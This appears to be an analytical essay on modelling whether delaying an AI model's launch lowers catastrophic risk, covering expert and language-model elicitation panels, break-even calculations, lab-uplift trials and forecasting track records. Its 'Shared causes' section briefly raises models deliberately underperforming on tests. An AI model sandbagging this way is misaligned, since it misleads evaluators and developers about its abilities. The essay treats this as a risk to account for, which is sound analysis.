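*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to build such models for AI risks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of them is ransomware, where attackers lock or steal a company's data and demand money. The method has six steps, which carry over to a launch delay fairly well:

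| Step | Ransomware | Launch delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Mid-level attackers extort a small company | M or a rival's model causes an incident |
| 2. Split them into factors | Attackers, attempts, chance of success, damage | Defects, repairs, rivals' reactions, rivals' safety |
| 3. Estimate the baseline | Attacks without AI | Launch on 1 March |
| 4. Choose indicators | Scores on hacking benchmarks | M's test results, size of M's lead |
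| 5. Ask how each factor changes | With AI at five levels of ability | With a launch on 1 September |
| 6. Simulate the total | Damage per year | Change in the probability of an incident |

Smaller questions are usually easier to answer, and the answers show which step matters most. But splitting a question can also leave things out. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about past break-ins, whereas a list of separate questions about each way in will probably miss some. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, so their combined answers describe no attack that could really happen. The *Methodology* therefore advises splitting a step until an expert can estimate it, but no further if there are data on the step as a whole and none on its parts.

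### Fifty estimates from each expert

In the cyber study, the expected damage per year is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 groups make 10 attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups and the damage per successful attack by a fifth each, and the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, the increases multiply and the total more than triples to about $32 million.

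The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. The baseline values came mostly from statistics that predate attackers' widespread use of AI, and an expert reviewed each model. To test this review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

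The indicators were two sets of tests for AI systems: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, they asked what value a factor would have if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that difficulty but usually failed at harder ones.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a two-round panel under the IDEA protocol, and nine accepted. Each expert had to estimate the ransomware model's ten factors at five levels of ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. This process takes weeks or months, and the experts completed it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

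The results suggest that the best AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it considerably further. Models have improved a lot since then, so the estimates for the stronger AI are probably more relevant now. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed, so a developer who measured only the success rate of attacks would have missed part of the increase.

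The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. The model also has known gaps. It doesn't increase the number of attackers when attacks succeed more often, although success would presumably attract more. It probably underestimates the total risk if a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

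### A model of a six-month delay

The simplest useful model of a delay has two sources of risk, M and the rivals' models. Suppose a panel gives these invented estimates of the probability of a serious incident:

| | Launch now | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| M | 4% | 2.5% |
| Rivals, if one rushes to take the lead | – | 9% (probability 30%) |
| Rivals, if none does | 6% | 5.5% (probability 70%) |
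| Total | 9.8% | 8.9% |

If the risks are independent, the total risk for an immediate launch is 1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.06), or 9.8%. With the delay, the rivals' average risk is 0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 5.5%, or 6.55%, and the total is 1 − (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0655), or 8.9%. The delay cuts the risk from M by more than a third, but it cuts the total by only 0.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 9%.

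Any path the model leaves out counts as having no effect. This model omits incidents inside the company while M waits for launch. If six more months of internal use added a risk of 0.5%, the total with the delay would be 9.3%, and half the benefit would be gone.

### Break-even points

The panel's least reliable estimate is probably the 30% chance of a rush, because it depends on decisions that rivals haven't made yet. If a rival rushes, the total risk with the delay is 11.3%, which is 1.5 points more than with an immediate launch. If no rival does, it is 7.9%, or 1.9 points less. The delay therefore reduces the total risk unless the chance of a rush reaches the break-even point of 1.9 / (1.9 + 1.5), or about 56%.

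This makes some disagreements harmless. Panellists who put the chance of a rush at 10% and 45% are far apart, but both answers favour the delay. The analyst can calculate a break-even point for each of the other estimates too:

| Estimate | Panel's figure | The delay stops helping above |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rush | 30% | 56% |
| Risk from M after the delay | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Rivals' risk if one rushes | 9% | 12% |

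These limits apply when only one estimate is wrong. If the chance of a rush is 45% and the risk from M after the delay is 3%, both are within their limits, but the total is 9.9% and the delay does slightly more harm than good.

### Shared causes

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if an incident with M and an incident with a rival's model are independent. That is doubtful, because developers train their models in similar ways and could all overlook the same weakness.

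Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a weakness exists. If it does, launching now carries a 16% risk from M and a 22% risk from rivals. If it doesn't, the risks are 1% and 2%. The averages are still 4% and 6%, but incidents are more likely to happen together. The probability that both M and a rival's model cause one triples from 0.24% to 0.72%, so the total risk falls from 9.8% to 9.3%. If the delay changes each risk in the same proportion as before, it lowers the total by 0.7 points instead of 0.9.

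The *Methodology* handles this by adding the shared cause to the network as a step that the others depend on. The panel then estimates each risk with and without that cause. Models may deliberately do badly in tests, or testers may not know how to bring out their full abilities. Either problem would be a shared cause, because it would make every risk estimate based on those tests too low. The *Methodology* predicts that the probability of tests understating abilities in this way will matter more than any other single number in such a model.

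### Carrying the ranges through

The experts also give ranges, which the analyst can combine with a simulation. The computer draws a value for each step from the experts' ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the result is. Combining all the low ends and all the high ends would give a range that is far too wide, since it's unlikely that every estimate is too low at once.

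In the cyber study, the simulation picked one expert at random for each draw and took all the values from that expert's answers, so a pessimist's estimates stayed together. For a launch delay, the analyst should also use the same draw for both launch dates. If M is unusually dangerous in March in one draw, the September launch in that draw has to start from the same dangerous M. Otherwise the simulation compares two different models and greatly exaggerates the uncertainty about the delay's effect.

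Suppose the panel considers all values from 0% to 60% equally plausible for the chance of a rush, and all values from 1.5% to 3.5% equally plausible for the risk from M after the delay. If the other figures stay fixed, the delay lowers the total risk in about 85% of random draws from these ranges. In 90% of draws, the change in total risk lies between a fall of 2.2 percentage points and a rise of 0.5.

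The delay still lowers the risk by 0.9 points on average. A developer who cares only about the average harm would make the same choice with or without the ranges. But the developer can use the ranges to see whether more evidence could change that choice, and here it could, because the delay raises the risk in about one draw in seven.

### Language models as panellists

A realistic model of a delay might have dozens of steps, and the developer might want to update it every month. No human panel would keep supplying that many estimates for long. *Scalable Delphi* examines whether language models could replace the panellists. One of its two researchers, Mario Fritz, also worked on the cyber study.

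The panel is five copies of a language model. Each gets the same written evidence and a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. They then go through the usual Delphi rounds, and another copy acts as mediator and summarises the answers. People only write the question and supply the evidence.

The researchers first tested the panel by hiding one AI system's known score on a hacking benchmark and having the panel estimate it from the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, estimates from panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other scores. These panels answered only once, so the test doesn't measure whether the feedback rounds help.

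The researchers then compared the AI panels with human experts. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with AI help, and their estimates differed by 17 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5. On the ransomware questions from the cyber study, the AI panels were close to the humans on probabilities but less so on quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues had found the same with their own simulated experts, whose estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. When Murray and colleagues combined all the factors, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

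This agreement may not extend to a launch delay, for several reasons. The panels predicted benchmark scores well because they had the scores of similar systems and knew the systems' names. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, two of the three correlations became negative. A panel on a launch delay has no list of similar delays to work from. The language models also disagreed most with the human experts, and with each other, on questions far from known cases. For example, in a scenario of strong warming, they expected melting ice sheets to raise the sea by 2050 about half as much as the human experts did. Where the models do agree with people, it may be because both have read the same reports.

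Having one language model play five roles is also not the same as consulting five experts. After the mediator's summary, different roles played by the same model differed by only 0.5 points on the ransomware questions, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.4. An organiser should therefore use models from several companies, and should not treat a narrow spread as a sign of certainty. But a developer would then have to send M's confidential test results to its rivals' models, or else rely on its own model to judge whether to delay that model's successor. It could avoid both by using models that it can download and run on its own computers. Two of the three that the researchers tried did about as well on the benchmarks as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

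For now, language models are probably most useful for testing the questionnaire. On one ransomware question, the simulated panels' estimates were oddly low. The background sheet gave both the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment ($550,000), and most of the simulated experts had started from the product of the two, although the question was about the payment alone. The researchers clarified the question, ran it again, and got answers close to the humans'. Finding this mistake with a human panel would have taken weeks. People who know the rivals should still estimate whether a rival will rush, because the whole decision may depend on that estimate.

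### Is the fall in risk worth the cost?

A delay that lowers the risk can still be a bad choice, because it costs money and other measures may achieve more. To compare the options, the developer can multiply the fall in the probability of an incident by the average harm an incident would do. Suppose the developer estimates that harm at $200 billion, including a small chance of a far worse incident. A fall of 0.87 percentage points is then worth about $1.7 billion, which justifies a delay that costs $1 billion in lost revenue and lost benefits to customers. The delay would break even if the average harm were about $114 billion.

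The $200 billion is a value judgement as well as a forecast, so the panel shouldn't be the only one to set it. The developer bears most of the cost of a delay but only a small part of the harm from an incident, so it would delay too rarely if it counted only its own losses.

The same calculation shows what further information is worth. The value-of-information measure used earlier to choose questions scores an answer by how much it changes the forecast, but for a decision, an answer has value only if it could change the choice. Suppose the 30% chance of a rush is an average of two cases. There is a 40% chance that a careless rival is close behind. If so, the chance of a rush is 60%, and if not, it is 10%. If the rival is close, the delay raises the total risk by 0.15 points, so it does $0.3 billion of harm on top of its $1 billion cost. A developer who knew this would launch without the delay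 and save $1.3 billion. Since there is a 40% chance of this case, finding out whether the rival is close is worth up to $0.52 billion, far more than a panel is likely to cost.

But the developer has other options too, again with invented figures:

| Option | Total risk | Value of the fall | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 9.8% | – | – | – |
| Six-month delay | 8.9% | $1.7 billion | $1 billion | $0.7 billion |
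| Launch with stronger safeguards | 8.8% | $1.9 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Staged access | 8.5% | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.1 billion |

The delay is better than an immediate launch but worse than both alternatives. Learning that no careless rival is close would raise the delay's net benefit to $2.1 billion, but that only matches the current figure for staged access, which would presumably rise too. The question about the rival therefore now offers little reason to choose the delay.

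The more important question now is how far the risk from M falls when only vetted organisations can use it. The figure for staged access assumes that it falls to 2.8%. If it falls only to 3%, for instance because some of those organisations let outsiders in, stronger safeguards become the better option. The developer should spend its remaining time with the panel on this question.

### A rule that depends on the lead

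Developers can commit to a rule in advance instead of repeating this calculation for every model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in July and includes a rule that depends on Anthropic's rivals. It covers "highly capable" models, which means roughly that they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI's own work is about to double the speed of AI progress.

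If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety measures, and to delay until it can. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

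The worked example supports the general idea, because a rush is unlikely if all rivals are far behind. But the effect of a delay depends on how much safer it makes the developer's own model, as well as on the developer's lead. In the example, the delay would lower the total risk even if a rush were certain, as long as it cut M's risk from 4% to less than about 0.8%. Anthropic's promise would lapse in that case, however much the extra time could reduce the risk.

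The policy also doesn't define a "significant" lead in months or "clear" evidence as a probability, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to rely on its best judgement. The promise requires clear evidence of a lead, so it doesn't bind Anthropic when it's unclear how far behind competitors are. A panel could help by estimating the chance that a competitor develops a comparable model within three, six or twelve months.

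Any such rule gives the developer a reason to interpret the facts in its own favor. Under the older version of the policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This was one of the justifications for rewriting the policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI. Under the new rule, a company that wants to launch has an incentive to conclude that its lead is gone. That is a good reason to have people outside the company estimate the lead.

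## How accurate such estimates are

If the developer launches M in March, people can later check the panel's forecasts for a March launch but not those for a September launch. Two experts might both put the risk of a serious incident at 5% for a March launch, while one thinks a delay would lower it to 4% and the other to 1%. After a March launch, they get the same score whether or not an incident occurs, even though they disagreed about how much a delay would reduce the risk, which is what the developer wanted to know.

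The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of a 5% chance of an incident scores 0.0025 if there is no incident and 0.9025 if there is one. The effect of a delay is a difference between two probabilities, and no single outcome can show whether an estimate of that difference was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that nobody can objectively resolve claims about what a policy would have done. All evidence on the accuracy of such estimates is therefore indirect.

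### Substitutes for the missing branch

The easiest substitute for testing these estimates directly is to score the panellists' forecasts of short-term indicators, such as a rival's next launch date. A good score shows that a panellist understands the industry, but not that she can predict how it would react to a different launch date.

Developers can run a randomized trial on a step in the risk model, though not on launches themselves. For example, a developer could randomly assign testing teams either two or six weeks with a model and compare the defects they find. The panel could forecast the result beforehand, so that its accuracy can be checked.

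Researchers can also test forecasters on past events whose outcomes the forecasters don't know. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that the company did most of the work on its AI forecaster this way, but treats live tournaments as the real test. Human experts on AI usually remember what happened after past launches. Even if they didn't, each launch happened on only one date, so its outcome can't show what a delay would have changed.

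Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose another substitute, called reciprocal scoring. Two teams of proven forecasters predict each other's median estimate and learn within days how accurate they were. In a randomized experiment, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by ordinary Brier scoring. Panels of superforecasters have also used it to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. But two teams can agree because they share a misconception, and no later outcome will reveal the mistake if they are estimating a policy's effect.

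Simulated worlds avoid this problem because researchers can run the same world twice, with and without a change.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The closest test for AI so far is a set of forecasts about a randomized trial. Active Site, a non-profit, wanted to know how much language models help novices in a wet lab, where people handle living cells and chemicals. A researcher who worked on the trial wrote for METR (2026) that one reason for it was the success of OpenAI's o3 on virology troubleshooting questions. Nobody knew whether novices could use such answers to do lab work successfully.

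The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of them without their biosecurity safeguards. This comparison is useful for assessing a launch delay because withholding a model leaves novices in roughly the same position as the internet-only group, as long as they have no other good model.

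Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of each group would complete all three tasks. These were the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Both groups of experts together | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
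| Virology experts alone | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The AI group did slightly worse, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). The percentages mean that about four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial is compatible with a true benefit of up to about 7 percentage points. The result therefore clearly contradicts the experts' forecasts but only narrowly contradicts those of the superforecasters.

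The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. FRI warns that the differences between the groups are noisy, and this order appeared in a little over 75% of its resampled data sets. The superforecasters' advantage also came mainly from predicting the baseline better. They correctly predicted that few novices would succeed at all but, like the experts, expected AI to double the success rate. A panel that gets only the baseline right is of little help to a developer who wants to know the relative effect of a mitigation.

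The trial may also understate how much AI can help. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, although the trend was not statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology problems done on a computer. A forecaster who knew only the computer results would have expected far too much from AI in the laboratory.

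### How the result changed estimates of epidemic risk

FRI had also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By FRI's own count, only 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, while 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, yet FRI describes this as most forecasters revising their estimates slightly downwards.

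That revision is for the whole panel. FRI also looked at the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Both falls are modest, given that the panel had expected a large benefit from AI and saw none. But the trial tested novices, so it is weak evidence about trained scientists who misuse AI.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median forecaster first expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. When FRI asked about an imagined repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. The estimate may depend partly on whether the question draws attention to AI, although the imagined trial also showed a larger benefit from AI than the panel had expected, and medians can differ in this way without any forecaster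 contradicting herself. A questionnaire about a launch delay could similarly make the delay seem more important than it is.

The forecasters' ranges also became much narrower after they saw the results and each other's forecasts, though only the results are evidence about the world.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, but they have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In August 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that the best AI would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by mid-2022. The actual score was 50.3%.

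In 2022, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity and about AI test results. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH test would exceed 55% in 2024. The best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. Some of them seem to have missed Minerva, a model that raised the record from 7% to 50% during the tournament, and their later forecasts were higher.

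FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. On one of these questions, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025.

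Later panels have made the same mistake, including the one in the July 2025 study of biological risk. FRI notes that benchmark results have been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations.

The specialists were less wrong about AI progress, while the superforecasters had smaller errors on how novices would do in the laboratory. This may be because superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for novices, who usually fail at difficult laboratory work, but badly for a technology that is improving unusually fast. With so few questions, this explanation is only a guess, but it supports having both groups on a launch-delay panel. Specialists would forecast what the models can do, and superforecasters would estimate how much difference those abilities make outside a test.

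### What an underestimate of progress does to a delay

A panel that underestimates how fast AI will improve could put the benefit of a delay too high or too low. Suppose model M adds one percentage point of risk for each year that it is the only model of its kind, and the panel expects a rival to match it after twelve months. The panel would then estimate that a six-month delay removes half a point. If the rival needs only two months, people who want to misuse such a model can use the rival's after that, and the delay removes less than 0.2 points.

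But the panel may also have underestimated what M can do. If models like M are three times as dangerous as the panel thought, the same two-month delay again lowers the risk by half a point, so the errors happen to cancel out in this invented case. If the rival were slightly faster and much more careless, the delay could raise the risk instead.

The organiser therefore cannot correct for forecasts that underestimate the pace of AI progress by adjusting the final answer. It is better to correct the forecasts themselves and recalculate the effect, for example with rivals catching up in half the time the panel expected. If the delay still lowers the risk, the panel's poor record on AI progress matters less.

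### Rerunning history in a computer

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS to test how accurately people judge what would have happened if something had been different. The agency noted in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that hardly any research had measured this. FOCUS used simulations because nobody can rerun real history.

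One of them was the strategy game Civilization V, with the computer playing against itself. Forecasters read a long report on a game in which the Inca had become the strongest power. They then predicted what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers ran the game many times with and without the river, so they could measure its average effect and compare it with the predictions.

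According to a 2020 Quartz article on the first round, 30 superforecasters answered about 100 such questions across four simulations. Their team came first, scoring 0.6 standard deviations higher on accuracy than a control group of students training as intelligence analysts. A team from the research company Raytheon BBN came second, at 0.37 standard deviations above the students. It recruited its members through advertisements and had them follow a strict routine of working alone and then together. A third team did about as well as the students.

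The superforecasters also won the round about an invented epidemic, in which they used data from a single county to estimate the effect of closing schools across an island. They had consulted epidemiologists, whose own later forecasts were "way off", according to one of the researchers. But the superforecasters found this simulation the hardest of the four.

These results suggest that skill at forecasting real events carries over to judging the effect of a change. They don't show how accurate the winners were, because a team can beat a group of students and still misjudge most of the effects. The forecasters also had information that a launch-delay panel won't have. In Civilization, they knew how the unchanged game had gone and could simulate 50 games to see what usually happens.

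The way a team's forecasts are combined can also affect accuracy. In a later FOCUS exercise, described in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), teams of three analysed simulated games for 12 hours over six days. Counting each person's first forecast as well as the final one improved the team's answer slightly. Giving more weight to people whose teammates were confident in them made it slightly worse. This is a reason for organisers to keep first-round answers and to be wary of weighting panel members by their colleagues' confidence in them.

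In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) apply the same idea to AI forecasters, using the similar game Freeciv. They copy a saved game, give one civilization 500 gold or a new form of government, and let the changed game run. The forecaster must predict the result without knowing how either version ends, which is closer to a launch-delay panel's position. By their measure, all nine AI models they tested forecast slightly better when told about the change.

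Other results are less encouraging. Ten people who made ordinary forecasts in the same game did about as well as someone who spreads the probability evenly over all possible answers. In a related analysis, a language model's long-range forecasts gave each civilization only a 10% chance of ending up with less than a certain amount of money, but about half of them did. Lee and colleagues also warn that the game's computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not transfer to opponents who adapt, as the rivals in an AI race do.

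### Energy costs and research spending

Energy research offers a test of such estimates. Governments have to decide how much to spend on research into technologies such as solar panels, and researchers have asked experts what these technologies would cost in the future, often under several levels of public spending. Some of the dates the experts were asked about have now passed, so their estimates can be compared with actual costs.

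*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked cost forecasts for six technologies, made by experts and by simple formulas, against actual costs in 2019. The formulas, which extrapolate from past costs using either time or the amount already built, did better overall than the experts. Almost all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress, perhaps because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

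The errors are in the same direction as those in forecasts of AI progress, which makes both harder to dismiss as bad luck. The comparison also suggests that when a launch-delay panel forecasts something with a long record, such as the best score on a benchmark, the organiser should show panellists a simple extrapolation and ask them to justify any departure from it.

The comparison is much weaker evidence of how accurately experts estimate the effect of a mitigation. Governments spent only one amount on research, so nobody knows what solar panels would have cost with twice the money. An expert could have overestimated costs at every level of spending and still have been right about the difference the spending made.

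### Rare events have no track record

The most common objection to such estimates is that nobody has shown any skill at predicting catastrophes. Scoring forecasts can't easily show this skill. If the true risk of some kind of event is 1%, a forecaster who always says 1% will eventually score better than one who always says 3%. But it takes about 400 independent questions before her lead is twice its typical random error, and no panellist will ever be scored on that many questions about catastrophes.

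Forecasting is harder for distant events. Tetlock said in 2015 that it is very hard to do noticeably better than chance on five-year questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, because a proper experiment would take at least ten years.

People with good short-term records also disagree about rare events. In FRI's survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Those who had best predicted the laboratory trial were only slightly less worried than the rest. In the 2022 tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side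 had materially changed the other's mind.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that forecasters don't need to see far ahead to be useful. They expect the best results from people who update short-range forecasts quickly enough for policymakers to adjust in time. This argument reasonably supports asking a panel every month whether a rival is catching up. It gives less support to a single estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, which remains close to guesswork even if the rest of the procedure is sound. The developer should rely more on estimates that can be checked soon, such as whether testers will find a serious defect, and treat the final probability as a way to compare options.

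### Experts may answer the political question

Panellists who want AI to slow down have a reason to say that a delay would reduce the risk, and those who own shares in the developer have a reason to say it wouldn't. Both groups may exaggerate without noticing.

Experiments with sports fans suggest that this kind of bias is hard to correct. In *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, Markman and Hirt asked people to explain why a particular team might win an upcoming American football game. Neutral participants then leaned towards that team, but fans favoured their own team even after explaining why the other might win. Asking a committed panellist to argue the opposite case may therefore do little to reduce bias, though AI experts asked for careful probabilities may be less biased than football fans.

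An expert may favour slowing down because she thinks it works, so a correlation between her politics and her estimate doesn't prove bias. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest a more informative test, which is to present the same choice with different starting points. The organiser could tell half the panel that the launch is planned for March and might move to September, and tell the other half the reverse. Both halves should give about the same risk estimates for each date. If they don't, some panellists are probably judging which option needs defending. The test would reveal a preference for the status quo, but it wouldn't detect a consistent preference for delays.

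Reciprocal scoring could also help, because a panellist who exaggerates gets a worse score if the other team doesn't expect her group to exaggerate. This fails if both teams are biased in the same direction, so the organiser should also compare how accurately people on each side of the debate forecast questions whose answers will become known.

### Numbers can lend false authority

"The delay lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points" sounds like a measurement, and a chief executive may repeat it without the range or the assumptions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock unintentionally provide an example of such a number. To illustrate the value of their methods, they suppose that better forecasts, questions and explanations each improve policy by 10% to 30%. They multiply the factors, conclude that the risk of extinction would fall from 8% to 5.7%, and convert this into 23 million expected lives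 saved. They admit that the inputs are guesswork, but readers will find the 23 million much easier to remember than that caveat.

Vague words can carry as much authority as numbers while making forecasters less accountable, so refusing to use numbers doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who says a delay "might" prevent an incident can claim to have been right whatever happens. A developer also can't weigh "might" against $1 billion in lost revenue, so someone will have to turn it into a number, perhaps without telling anyone.

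Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, considers verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate on their own, but warns that experts tend to be overconfident and that some questions have no real experts. Like the nuclear regulators, he does not accept elicitation as a substitute for research, and he adds that elicitation isn't cheap.

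By that standard, it is easier to justify asking a panel how rivals would react to a launch delay than asking it about abilities of M that the developer could have tested.
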